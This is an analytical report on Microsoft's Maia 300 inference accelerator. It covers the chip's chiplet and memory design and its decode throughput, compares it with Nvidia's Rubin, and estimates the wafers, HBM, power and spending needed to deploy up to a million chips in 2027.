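TSMC announced in July that it would invest another $100 billion in Arizona, bringing the planned total to $265 billion. Wei expected the new money to pay for at least four more plants, some for processes of 2 nanometers and below and others for packaging. TSMC has set no firm schedule because it wants to adjust the pace to demand. Of TSMC's Arizona projects, only the second fab, which will make 3-nanometer wafers, is due to start early enough that it could affect Maia's supply in 2027, and its first finished accelerators would arrive at the very end of that year.

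Arizona also needs enough packaging capacity for the wafers made there. Without it, TSMC has to fly them to Taiwan, where they wait for the same packaging lines as other wafers. The Arizona wafers would still be useful, but they would not relieve the packaging shortage or make the supply chain independent of Taiwan. Amkor is building a packaging plant in Arizona and, as of 2025, planned to begin production there in early 2028.

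TSMC is also considering production outside Arizona. Wei said in October that the company had sent a team to Texas to assess possible sites. It was also discussing using capacity at Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip factory, on the condition that TSMC run the plant. Both ideas were at an early stage, so neither can add to chip supply in 2027.

A $2 billion manufacturing partnership with GlobalFoundries, which Chang also reported in October, may bring results sooner because GlobalFoundries already has working fabs in the United States. But GlobalFoundries stopped developing leading-edge processes in 2018, and none of its fabs makes 2- or 3-nanometer chips. It could take over simpler products, such as power-management chips, but TSMC's own fabs would still have to make the processors for an accelerator like Maia 300.

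## The Maia 300 design, made public in October 2026

Microsoft presented Maia 300 on 12 October 2026. The chip needs all the parts that were scarce that year. *Deep dive into Azure Maia 300 architecture* (Borkar and Dighe, 2026) described the design and showed a prototype. Production systems were not due until 2027, so Microsoft's performance figures are estimates and don't come from machines in daily use.

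### Seven chiplets and eight memory stacks

Each package contains seven chiplets, as Deutscher (2026) reported in *Microsoft debuts multichiplet Maia 300 inference accelerator*. Four do the computing, two move data in and out of the accelerator, and one manages power and collects measurements of the chip's condition. Eight HBM4 stacks next to them provide 288 GB of memory and a total bandwidth of 18 terabytes per second, compared with 216 GB and 7 terabytes per second in Maia 200.

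TSMC makes the computing chiplets on N2P. According to Peddie, the circuits that control memory and handle input and output are on separate silicon, which Microsoft designed for bandwidth, connectivity and cost. This fits The Express Tribune's report that Maia 300 uses a cheaper 3-nanometer process for the parts that move data.

Microsoft had little choice but to divide the processor. Maia 200 is already almost as large as a single piece of silicon can be, so a bigger processor has to be made of several pieces. Smaller pieces also have a better yield.

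The design uses two processes because a newer process makes the transistors that do arithmetic smaller and more efficient but does much less for the circuits that send signals over wires to memory and other chips. Those circuits would take up nearly as much room on an N2P wafer as on an N3 wafer.

The direct savings are small. Press reports put the price of an N3 wafer at around $20,000, about $10,000 less than an N2 wafer. If one accelerator's supporting circuits cover 300 mm², making them on N3 saves about $40. Microsoft probably benefits more from the N2P capacity this frees, because it can fill every N2P wafer it gets with computing chiplets.

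Separate chiplets may also make later versions easier to develop. If Maia 300's network controller is on one of the data chiplets, Microsoft could improve the controller by replacing that chiplet and keeping the other six, whereas improving Maia 200's controller would require a whole new chip.

### Keeping data near the arithmetic

Splitting the processor puts some of the memory farther from each computing chiplet. Software on Maia 200 can treat all the HBM as equally close, but a Maia 300 computing chiplet gets data faster, and with less energy, from a stack beside it than from one at the other end of the package. If Microsoft divided the memory evenly, each computing chiplet has two nearby stacks with a combined capacity of 72 GB and a combined bandwidth of 4.5 terabytes per second.

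Software therefore has to place data well. For example, a table of 16,384 by 16,384 weights in one layer of a model takes up 134 MB in FP4. If the software scattered the table over all eight stacks, only a quarter of each chiplet's data would be nearby, and about 100 MB would have to cross between chiplets every time the model used the layer. The software can instead cut the table into four parts and store each beside the chiplet that will multiply it. The chiplets then have to share only the inputs, which come to about 3 MB for 100 users in a 16-bit format.

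Deutscher says the chiplets keep data in their own SRAM when they can and otherwise use a nearby stack. As in Maia 200, software decides in advance where each piece of data goes and when it moves.

Planning this far ahead works because most AI calculations are "data oblivious", a term Microsoft uses in its August 2026 paper on Maia 200. The chip reads the same weights in the same order whatever the prompt, so a compiler can write the whole schedule before the first request arrives. Mixture-of-experts models are a partial exception, because the choice of experts depends on the token. For these models, Maia 200 prepares a transfer to every possible destination. Once the vector processor identifies the experts a token needs, a small control processor in the same tile starts the right transfers within a few clock cycles.

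A cache would make this planning unnecessary, but according to the paper, the extra circuitry adds 30% to 35% in area and energy, and delay rises by 10% to 15%. The paper also cites an experiment in which programmers moved scientific programs by hand from caches to software-managed memory. The programs ran 13% faster on average, which is a small gain for so much manual work unless a few programs handle an enormous number of requests, as they do at Microsoft. Good planning is probably even more important on Maia 300, since the software can now also put data in the wrong stack.

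Smaller number formats reduce how much data the chip has to move. Maia 300 improves support for MXFP4, the 4-bit format of the MX family, and adds storage formats of less than 3 bits. The chip converts numbers stored in these formats to a wider format before multiplying them, so the storage formats speed up reading but not arithmetic.

At 3 bits per weight, a model with 100 billion weights would shrink from 50 GB in FP4 to about 38 GB, not counting the scale factors. But a 3-bit number can take only eight values, so the rounding errors are larger than in FP4. Engineers will probably use the smallest formats only for the parts of a model where larger rounding errors do little harm.

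Microsoft also gave the vector processors new instructions for softmax, a step in attention that turns scores for the earlier tokens into proportions. These instructions should ease the bottleneck that helped limit attention on Maia 200 to a third of the chip's peak FP8 throughput.

### What the extra bandwidth does for decode

If each decode pass reads 50 GB of weights, a bandwidth of 7 terabytes per second allows at most 140 passes a second, and 18 terabytes per second allows at most 360. A single user could therefore get up to 360 tokens per second from one Maia 300.

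This calculation leaves out batching. If 100 conversations share each pass, the chip could produce up to 36,000 tokens per second in total, while each user still gets 360.

Stored context lowers throughput further. If each conversation's key-value cache takes up 1 GB, the chip reads 150 GB per pass instead of 50 GB. Maia 300 then completes 120 passes and generates 12,000 tokens per second, compared with 47 passes and about 4,700 tokens on Maia 200.

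Operators can also split a model across several chips. With four chips, each reads only 12.5 GB, which would allow 1,440 passes a second if the chips did not have to exchange results. Microsoft's paper estimates that a small message takes up to 4 microseconds to pass through Maia 200's switches. In a model with 80 layers and two exchanges per layer, that delay adds 0.64 milliseconds to every pass. If Maia 300's network has the same delay, four chips would reach about 750 passes a second, and using all 96 chips in a rack would only double that to about 1,500.

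Chips also fall short of their peak bandwidth. In Microsoft's tests of matrix multiplication, Maia 200 reached at most 56% of its peak bandwidth when memory limited its speed, as it usually does in decode. Microsoft attributes this to the tests' small matrices. At 56% of peak bandwidth, the limits in the example would fall from 140 to about 80 passes on Maia 200, and from 360 to about 200 on Maia 300.

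Few people can read 360 tokens per second, so the extra bandwidth is often more useful for serving more users or longer conversations. Microsoft's paper gives typical targets of 20 to 30 milliseconds per token. Maia 200 takes 31 milliseconds to read its entire memory, so it cannot meet those targets if every pass uses all of that memory. Maia 300 has a third more memory but takes 16 milliseconds to read it all.

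Microsoft increased the chip's arithmetic speed much less. Peddie puts the gain at up to 36%, which probably refers to each chip and would mean a peak of about 14 petaflops in FP4. Ignoring the key-value cache, Maia 300 would need about 190 simultaneous users to keep its arithmetic units busy, compared with 360 for Maia 200. This balance suits Microsoft's intended workloads, which are long documents and conversations, quick chats, and agents that make many model calls in a row.

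### One network for 12,288 chips

Each of the 128 racks in a full superpod holds 24 trays. Each tray holds four accelerators with their own host processor, memory and storage, so the rack needs no separate trays for host processors. Liquid removes more than 80% of the heat, and air cools the host's memory and storage. In data centers without a water supply for the racks, Microsoft can add a heat exchanger.

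Microsoft changed the connections inside the tray. In Maia 200, the direct links among the tray's four chips used 20 of each chip's 28 network ports, leaving only eight for switches. This reduced the number of switches and cables and helped keep the network below 20% of the system's cost, but a chip could exchange data much faster with the other three chips in its tray than with the rest of the rack.

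Direct links connect Maia 300 accelerators only in pairs. Six switch chips, in three liquid-cooled trays, connect all 96 accelerators in a rack over electrical cables. A second tier of switches connects the racks with optical links, which carry signals over longer distances.

The larger group of chips in the rack gives engineers more freedom in dividing a model. Chips that split one table of weights have to exchange results in every layer, so Microsoft keeps them in the same rack. It can put different experts, or different groups of layers, in different racks because tokens make fewer trips between racks that way.

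Many AI systems use one network within a rack and another between racks, so data leaving the rack must pass through the host processor or a separate network card. Maia 300, like Maia 200, uses a single Ethernet network for both, so an accelerator can send data to any other in the superpod without that step.

Bandwidth between racks is still limited. In Maia 200's network, each first-tier switch has 96 ports for chips and 32 for the second tier. If every chip sends data through the second tier at once, each gets a third of its switched bandwidth. According to Deutscher, Maia 300's network can shift bandwidth between traffic inside the rack and traffic between racks, depending on the workload.

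A single network also makes it easier to replace failed chips. If accelerators lasted five years on average, a full superpod would lose six or seven a day. Scheduling software can move their work to spare capacity in another rack without engineers having to rewrite the kernels.

### Moving conversations from prefill to decode

Prefill and decode interfere with each other when they run on the same chips. Processing a prompt of 100,000 tokens with the 100-billion-weight model requires at least 2 × 10^16 operations, which would take one Maia 300 almost 1.5 seconds at its probable FP4 peak. If the chip were also generating replies for other users, those users could wait that long for a token that should arrive within 30 milliseconds.

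Microsoft therefore runs prefill and decode on separate groups of accelerators. The prefill group sends the finished key-value cache over the network to a decode group, which stores it in HBM and generates the reply.

The transfer is fairly quick. Suppose the cache for the 100,000-token prompt is 20 GB. A Maia 200 chip can send 400 GB per second through its switches, so at the same rate the transfer would take 50 milliseconds. If every chip were sending data to other racks at once, it would take 150 milliseconds. Even that is short compared with the prefill, and much of the transfer can happen during the prefill if the system sends each layer's cache as soon as it is ready. Microsoft's paper gives targets of 0.3 to 4 seconds for the first token of a reply, so there is usually time for the transfer.

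Microsoft can size each group separately. A service that analyzes long documents needs more accelerators for prefill, while a chat service with short questions and long answers needs more for decode. Because both groups use the same hardware, operators could move accelerators between them if demand changes during the day.

The chips may still run at different settings. On Maia 200, Microsoft can set the clock speeds of the computing clusters and the memory separately. It runs both fast in prefill but slows the clusters in decode to save power, since they would often be waiting for data anyway.

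### Seven times the throughput per rack

Microsoft says that a full Maia 300 rack can produce up to seven times as many tokens as a Maia 200 rack. Part of the gain comes from the rack having 96 chips instead of 48. Peddie calculates that the gain per chip is about 3.5 times.

The main specifications do not fully explain even that. The new rack has 5.1 times the memory bandwidth of the old one and, if the 36% applies to each chip, 2.7 times the arithmetic throughput. Those would be the respective speedups for workloads limited only by bandwidth or only by arithmetic.

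A response-time target can make the difference larger. For example, a mixture-of-experts model might have 2 terabytes of weights spread over a whole rack, with conversations that each need 10 GB of stored context and a limit of 20 milliseconds per token. In that time, a Maia 200 rack can read 6.7 terabytes at its peak bandwidth. After reading the weights, it has enough bandwidth left for 472 conversations, or about 24,000 tokens per second.

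A Maia 300 rack can fill all 27.6 terabytes of its memory and still read everything in 16 milliseconds. It has room for about 2,560 conversations and produces 160,000 tokens per second, 6.8 times as many as a Maia 200 rack. Without the time limit, the Maia 200 rack could also fill its memory, and the ratio would fall to 5.9. With a much smaller model, the ratio would be close to 5.1 with or without the limit.

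A sevenfold gain is therefore believable for very large models with long conversations and fairly strict response times. The gain would be much smaller for services that mostly process prompts. The new number formats could also contribute. If Microsoft assumed that weights are stored in fewer bits on Maia 300 than on Maia 200, some of the gain would come from compressing the model, which might make it less accurate.

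Microsoft also claims more than 2.5 times the performance per watt of Maia 200. If this refers to the same workload, a Maia 300 rack draws at most 2.8 times as much power as a Maia 200 rack. Peddie gives a maximum of 167 kilowatts for a Maia 300 rack, so a Maia 200 rack would have to draw at least 60 kilowatts, or about 1.2 kilowatts per chip. That is reasonable for a 750-watt chip plus its share of the servers, network and cooling, so the two claims are consistent.

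The efficiency gain comes almost entirely from memory bandwidth. The chip draws 1 kilowatt, according to *Microsoft Maia 300* (Schilling, 2026). That is a third more than Maia 200's limit, for 36% more arithmetic, so arithmetic per watt hardly changes, while bandwidth per watt nearly doubles. An operator that uses the chips mainly for prefill is unlikely to get close to 2.5 times the efficiency.

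### 40% more tokens per megawatt

Microsoft's most prominent claim is its estimate that the Maia 300 system will produce 40% more tokens per megawatt than "leading GPU-based systems". The phrase doesn't specify a GPU, model or response time. Deutscher thought it probably referred to Nvidia's products. InfoQ's *Microsoft Commits Maia to Multi-Gigawatt Inference, and Its Efficiency Metric Draws Questions* (2026) reported that practitioners had questioned the claim.

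Tokens per megawatt is a sensible measure for a company that is short of electricity, but the result depends heavily on how fast each user gets a reply. Take one Maia 300 running the 50 GB model, with 1 GB of stored context per user:

| Users | Data read per pass | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 GB | 300 | 3,000 |
| 50 | 100 GB | 180 | 9,000 |
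| 200 | 250 GB | 72 | 14,400 |

The same chip produces almost five times as many tokens with 200 users as with 10, and its power consumption would rise far less. A company could create a 40% advantage just by choosing a larger batch for its own chip than for its competitor's. A fair comparison has to use the same model, accuracy and speed per user.

Microsoft's engineers had recognized this problem. In January, Dighe and Levin described inference in terms of an "efficient frontier", a curve of the best results a system can achieve under different constraints. One system may be ahead at one point on the curve and behind at another, which a single percentage doesn't show.

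Power figures also depend on whether they cover only the accelerators, the complete racks, or the whole data center with its cooling plant. A Maia 300 chip draws 1 kilowatt, but its share of a full rack's power is about 1.7 kilowatts.

Microsoft's claims for Maia 200 show how much such figures can vary. The August paper said that the chip used 15% less energy than any other accelerator in Microsoft's fleet, which would mean 18% more tokens from the same energy. In October, Microsoft said that Maia 200 produced 1.7 times as many tokens per watt as leading GPUs in Teams, Copilot and Cowork (Chiappetta, 2026, *Microsoft's Maia 300 AI Chip Aims To Make AI Cheaper And Faster*). Both may be true, because the October figure covers only a few of Microsoft's applications and the company may have improved the software in the meantime.

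The October figure for Maia 200 is also hard to reconcile with the one for Maia 300. If Maia 200 is 1.7 times as efficient as leading GPUs and Maia 300 is 2.5 times as efficient as Maia 200, then Maia 300 should be more than four times as efficient as those GPUs. Microsoft claimed only 1.4 times. Most likely, it compared Maia 300 with newer GPUs, though it may also have used a broader set of workloads.

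### Comparison with Nvidia's Rubin

The newer GPU is most likely Rubin, from Nvidia's 2026 generation. Deutscher noted that Rubin and Maia 300 both have 288 GB of HBM4, but that Maia's bandwidth is about 20% lower. Nvidia lists Rubin's bandwidth as 22 terabytes per second.

Both chips have eight memory stacks, so the difference in memory bandwidth comes from the speed of each stack. Maia 300 needs 2.25 terabytes per second from each stack and Rubin needs 2.75. The lower speed could help Microsoft obtain memory, because manufacturers may be able to sell it working stacks that are too slow for Nvidia.

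Rubin uses more power than Maia 300. The table below compares full racks, using Nvidia's specifications for its 72-GPU Vera Rubin rack and press estimates of that rack's power. The arithmetic for Maia 300 assumes that the 36% increase applies to each chip.

| | Maia 300 rack | Vera Rubin rack |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 96 | 72 |
| HBM4, terabytes | 27.6 | 20.7 |
| Memory bandwidth, TB/s | 1,728 | 1,584 |
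| Peak FP4, petaflops | about 1,300 | up to 3,600 |
| Power, kilowatts | up to 167 | 190 to 230 |
| Bandwidth per kilowatt, TB/s | 10.3 | 6.9 to 8.3 |
| Peak FP4 per kilowatt, petaflops | 7.9 | 16 to 19 |

Maia 300 has 24% to 50% more memory bandwidth per kilowatt than Rubin, so a 40% advantage in tokens per megawatt is plausible for decode. Rubin can do about twice as much arithmetic per kilowatt, so it should be more efficient at prefill. For a service that handles both, the more efficient chip would depend on the mix of long prompts and long replies.

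Microsoft could combine the two chips by running prefill on Nvidia's GPUs and decode on Maia. It would then have to move the key-value cache between systems with different networks and number formats, which is much harder than moving it within a superpod.

Rubin also came out earlier, in 2026, while Microsoft planned to start production deployments of Maia 300 in 2027. Nvidia plans to follow Rubin in the second half of 2027 with Rubin Ultra, which has considerably more memory per GPU. If Maia 300 is as late as Maia 200 was, the 40% advantage over "leading" GPUs may refer to a generation that Nvidia has already replaced.

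## From 300,000 chips to a plan for gigawatts, October to December 2026

Microsoft presented Maia 300 in San Jose at the summit of the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares designs for data center hardware, according to a Yahoo Finance story in Slashdot's *Microsoft Reveals Maia 300 AI Chip* (2026). On the same day, Microsoft announced that from 2027 it plans to expand the Maia family to several gigawatts and make it the primary system for inference across its products and services. Satya Nadella called the plan the company's "biggest bet yet on our own silicon", according to Times of Oman's *Microsoft to scale in-house AI chips to multi-gigawatt deployments from 2027* (2026).

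"Primary" is a loose term, and Peddie pointed out that Microsoft had not said what share of its AI work Maia would handle, whether measured in requests, computing power or money. Maia could be the primary system with 40% of the work if several kinds of GPU shared the rest.

### Where the million-chip figure comes from

The number comes from a Reuters story, carried by The Express Tribune, which reported that Microsoft said it "plans to deploy potentially more than a million of them next year" for its internal AI services. That wording does not commit Microsoft to a million. Reuters attributed the number to the company, whereas the August figures came from one unnamed person. Reuters also interviewed Rani Borkar, who runs Azure's hardware business, but did not link the number to Borkar or anyone else by name.

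In Reuters' sentence, "them" refers to Maia 300 chips. But Reuters also said the gigawatt plan was for Maia 300, while Times of Oman and InfoQ both applied it to the whole Maia family, so Reuters may have narrowed the chip count in the same way. The distinction matters if Microsoft keeps making Maia 200 in quantity during 2027, because the older chip doesn't need 2-nanometer wafers or HBM4.

The million chips are planned for 2027, but Microsoft would only start adding the gigawatts that year and could take several years to reach the full amount.

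### From chips to power

A rack of 96 Maia 300 chips uses up to 167 kilowatts, or 1.74 kilowatts per chip. The building needs more power for cooling and for losses in its electrical equipment. The table includes an assumed 20% for this, a fairly typical overhead for a modern data center.

| | 300,000 chips | 1 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| Racks | 3,125 | 10,400 |
| Full superpods | 24 | 81 |
| Power of the racks, gigawatts | 0.52 | 1.74 |
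| Power including the building, gigawatts | 0.63 | 2.1 |

The Straits Times' *Microsoft bets on home-grown AI chip to challenge Nvidia* (2026) compared several gigawatts with the output of several large nuclear reactors. Running 300,000 chips would need a little over half a reactor's output. A million would need about two reactors, the least that "several gigawatts" could reasonably mean. The two October figures are therefore consistent if Microsoft counts the power of whole buildings. If it counts only the racks, reaching two gigawatts would take 1.15 million chips. These figures assume maximum power draw, and the average would be lower because the racks are not always fully busy.

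Nvidia's GB300 rack, which Reuters used for comparison, draws about 142 kilowatts and holds 72 GPUs, or 1.97 kilowatts per GPU. A Maia 300 rack uses 18% more power but holds a third more accelerators. A million GB300 GPUs would need almost 2 gigawatts, not counting the power used by the building itself. GB300 belongs to Nvidia's 2025 generation, so it will be a rather dated comparison by 2027.

If Microsoft kept adding a gigawatt of data center capacity per quarter, the rate it reported in April, a million Maia 300 chips would use about half of the capacity it adds in 2027, and 300,000 would use less than a sixth. The larger plan is possible at that rate, but only if Maia gets a very large share of the new capacity or replaces older machines.

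To deploy a million chips in a year, Microsoft would also have to install 28 or 29 racks every day, enough to complete a superpod every four and a half days. If the first production racks don't arrive until July, Microsoft would have to install them twice as fast.

### From chips to wafers

Each Maia 300 has four computing chiplets, so 300,000 chips need 1.2 million working ones and a million chips need 4 million. A common approximation for the number of rectangular chips that fit on a round wafer is

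N = π(d/2)² / S − πd / √(2S)

where d is the diameter of the wafer and S is the area of one chip. The first term divides the wafer's area by the chip's area. The second subtracts the incomplete chips around the edge.

The estimate below assumes that each computing chiplet measures 200 mm². Maia 200 measures 820 mm², and perhaps 70% of that area holds circuits that in Maia 300 are on the computing chiplets. Raising the arithmetic speed by 36% at the same density would take about 780 mm², or 195 mm² for each of four chiplets. Because the 200 mm² figure is a guess, the table also includes larger sizes. The yields come from the earlier formula, again assuming one fatal defect per 10 cm².

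| Area of a chiplet | Chiplets per wafer | Yield | Working chiplets per wafer | Wafers for 300,000 chips | Wafers for 1 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 mm² | 306 | 82% | 250 | 4,800 | 16,000 |
| 300 mm² | 197 | 74% | 146 | 8,200 | 27,400 |
| 400 mm² | 143 | 67% | 96 | 12,500 | 41,700 |

A new process like N2P may have more defects. If it had twice as many, a million chips would take 19,500 wafers with 200 mm² chiplets and about 62,000 with 400 mm² chiplets. But fewer chiplets would go to waste if Maia 300 has spare compute blocks, as Maia 200 does.

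These are small numbers for TSMC. If N2 output reaches the 100,000 wafers a month that analysts expected for the end of 2026, a million Maia 300 chips would take 1.3% to 3.5% of a year's production at that rate, and 300,000 would take 1% at most. The capacity TSMC plans to add in 2027 would make these shares smaller.

The share is higher during the months when these wafers have to be started. Production and installation take so long that a chip has to start as a wafer by about spring or early summer of 2027 to be running by the end of that December. If TSMC spread the wafers for a million chips over nine months, it would start 1,800 to 4,600 wafers a month, or roughly 2% to 5% of N2 output.

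Going from 300,000 chips to a million would require another 11,000 to 29,000 N2P wafers. TSMC could make them, but because every line is full, it would have to take them from another customer's allocation or give Microsoft part of the new capacity. Chang described Microsoft as an early adopter of the 2-nanometer process, so it would compete for wafers before most of that new capacity exists.

The supporting chiplets are less of a problem. If the two that move data measure 150 mm² each, a million accelerators need about 5,600 N3 wafers, less than 4% of one month's expected output.

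### Memory and packaging

Each Maia 300 uses eight HBM4 stacks, so 300,000 chips need 2.4 million stacks and a million chips need 8 million. At 36 GB per stack, 8 million stacks hold 288 petabytes (288 million gigabytes). Each Maia 300 takes as many stacks from the market as one of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs.

A 36 GB stack typically contains 12 memory chips of 3 GB. If 11% of the stacks fail during assembly, as in the earlier example, memory makers need 108 million chips to produce 8 million good stacks, enough for a million accelerators. A wafer holds 448 memory chips of about 140 mm² each. If 80% of the chips work, a million accelerators require about 300,000 memory wafers, and 300,000 accelerators require about 90,000.

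A million Maia 300 chips would therefore use almost a month of Samsung's and SK Hynix's combined HBM output, at the rates estimated around the end of 2025. That is more than 7% of a year's production, and at least twice Maia's estimated share of N2 wafers. Since that output includes older generations of HBM, the chips' share of HBM4 output would be higher.

Memory also costs more than the computing silicon. Press reports in late 2025 put the price of an HBM4 stack at around $550. At that price, 8 million stacks would cost $4.4 billion. The N2P wafers in the table would cost between $0.5 billion and $1.3 billion at $30,000 per wafer.

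Packaging could take up a share of TSMC's capacity similar to that of the 2-nanometer wafers. If TSMC packages Maia 300 with CoWoS at the largest current size, which fits 12 packages on a wafer, then 300,000 accelerators need 25,000 interposer wafers and a million need 83,000. Those 83,000 wafers would be about 3.5% of the CoWoS output expected for 2027. A smaller package would reduce both wafer counts.

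For Microsoft, however, it would be an enormous increase. Morgan Stanley estimates Marvell's 2026 demand, which covers chips for both Amazon and Microsoft, at only about 50,000 wafers. A million Maia 300 chips in the largest packages would need well over that.

### Who would use the chips

The services likely to move first are those Microsoft is putting on Maia 200. By October, Microsoft was installing the chip in Europe and Australia as well as the United States, Times of Oman reported. Scott Guthrie, who heads Microsoft's cloud and AI business, expected GitHub Copilot and Foundry to follow Microsoft Copilot onto it by the end of the year. The chip runs OpenAI's and Microsoft's models and several open-source families. As Peddie noted, Microsoft can therefore change the hardware behind a service without changing the model a customer sees.

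Do these services need a million Maia 300 chips? *Microsoft's cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026) reports that Copilot had 30 million paid seats in the summer, up from 20 million a quarter earlier. In the earlier example of a very large model with long conversations, a Maia 300 rack produced 160,000 tokens per second. Average output would be lower, because some chips process prompts, traffic falls at night and no chip reaches its peak for long. If racks averaged 30% of that rate, a million chips would write about 43 trillion tokens a day, or 1.4 million for every paid Copilot seat.

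Ordinary chat could not use all the capacity of these machines, because nobody reads a million words a day. Agents could come much closer. An agent that works on a program for hours may call the model hundreds of times, and most of the text it produces is never meant for a person to read. Usage is also growing fast. Nadella said in October that daily Copilot users had increased almost 50% in a quarter and more than fivefold in a year (陆, 2026, *微软最新财报出炉*). GitHub Copilot, Foundry and the training of MAI models would add to the demand. Even so, a million chips in 2027 would be a bet that people will hand over much more work to agents.

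In *报道：微软明年将大规模部署自研AI芯片，目标推理效率提升40%*, 李 relayed a Bloomberg report that Microsoft had no plans for the time being to rent Maia directly to outside customers, whereas Google and Amazon rent out their own chips. Borkar explained that Microsoft's own AI services were already large enough and that the company wanted to serve itself first.

The term "outside user" is hard to define for Maia. A company that buys answers from an OpenAI model through Foundry pays for tokens, and Microsoft decides which chip produces them. Once Foundry uses Maia, many outside companies will depend on the chip without renting it or knowing about it. This arrangement suits a new accelerator well, because Microsoft's engineers adapt the software once and customers don't have to change anything.

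### Anthropic

Anthropic was among the customers Microsoft hoped to win for Maia 300, according to the August report. Rooprai had also relayed a report that Anthropic was in talks to use Microsoft's chips. If Microsoft does not rent Maia to outsiders, Anthropic cannot use it the way it uses Trainium or TPUs. The October plan looks more like the fallback described in August, with Maia for Microsoft's own work and GPUs for Azure's customers. But the word "first" leaves room for other uses, and Microsoft could still make an exception for one very large customer.

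Anthropic will be a major Microsoft customer either way. Herrera reported that Anthropic's prospectus, published in October before its stock market listing, disclosed a commitment to spend at least $44.9 billion on Microsoft's computing services between November 2026 and May 2033, regardless of how much it uses. That is a little under $7 billion a year, or about 5% of Azure's current annual rate of revenue. Azure brought in $33.2 billion in the September quarter, the first for which Microsoft published the number (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*).

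The commitment is not evidence of a deal over Maia. Herrera names no chips in describing it, and when Anthropic first agreed to buy $30 billion of Azure capacity in November 2025, the companies said it would start with Nvidia's systems. But a customer of this size could use a lot of Maia chips. At an assumed price of $2 per accelerator per hour, $6.9 billion a year would rent about 390,000 accelerators around the clock, more than the total in the August report.

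Microsoft does not name Claude among the models that Maia runs. Before Anthropic could use the chips, its engineers would have to write new kernels and tests, and possibly choose new number formats, even though they are used to three other kinds of accelerator. They are more likely to do this work for several hundred thousand chips than for a trial.

### Microsoft's spending

Microsoft spent $45.2 billion on capital investment, mainly data centers and their equipment, in the quarter that ended in September 2026. Bishop noted that the company had forecast more than $50 billion. Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, attributed the figure partly to other companies' delays in delivering capacity. She expected spending of more than $50 billion in the following quarter and about $170 billion for the calendar year, down from the "more than $175 billion" Microsoft had previously announced.

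Hood also said that Microsoft's customers still wanted more than it could supply, so the lower figure is not a sign of weaker demand. It suggests that money is not Microsoft's main constraint. If the delays affected data centers, similar delays in 2027 could hold up Maia even if every wafer and memory stack arrived on time.

Microsoft could afford the chips. At the $16,000 per chip assumed in the break-even example, 300,000 chips would cost $4.8 billion and a million would cost $16 billion. If Microsoft invested $50 billion a quarter throughout 2027, a million chips would account for 8% of the year's total. Servers, networking and electricity, at $15,000 per chip, would raise the cost of a million chips to $31 billion, though Microsoft would pay for the electricity over several years and does not count it as capital investment.

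Memory prices could change this calculation. According to 陆, Hood said the September quarter's spending included higher memory and storage costs. If the price of an HBM4 stack doubled from $550, each Maia 300 would cost $4,400 more, or $4.4 billion more for a million chips. GPUs would probably become more expensive too, so Maia might not lose its advantage.

### Continued purchases of GPUs

Microsoft spent $34 billion, about three-quarters of its investment in the September quarter, on short-lived equipment, mainly processors and GPUs. Maia chips can only have been a small part of that. Even 90,000 Maia 200 chips, the most that "tens of thousands" could mean, would have cost $1.4 billion at $16,000 each, and Microsoft had spread their production over more than one quarter. Microsoft still ran most of its inference on Nvidia's GPUs in October, 李 reported.

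Microsoft has also kept ordering Nvidia's newest products. Converge Digest reported in March 2026 that Microsoft had started up its first Vera Rubin rack. In April it reported that Nscale, which builds AI data centers and rents out their capacity, would supply Microsoft with more than 30,000 Rubin GPUs in Norway. That contract alone is comparable in size to all Maia 200 production by August. Thirty thousand Rubin GPUs have about the same total memory bandwidth as 37,000 Maia 300 chips.

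A million Maia 300 chips have as much memory bandwidth as 818,000 Rubin GPUs, which would cost $33 billion at $40,000 each, about what Microsoft now spends on short-lived equipment in a quarter. For decode, Microsoft could therefore buy the Maia chips instead and pay roughly half as much. It would save less on prefill, for which Rubin is the stronger chip.

Microsoft also needs GPUs to rent to Azure customers and to train large models, since it canceled its own training chip. Demand exceeds supply, so Microsoft has little reason to cancel an order with Nvidia.

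AMD may have more to lose than Nvidia if Microsoft buys fewer outside chips for its own inference, because AMD has fewer training customers and less existing software to fall back on. Yahoo Finance named both companies as suppliers on which Microsoft wants to depend less. Azure has offered AMD's MI300X accelerators since 2024, and Microsoft used them to run OpenAI's models, the same kind of work it now wants to give to Maia.
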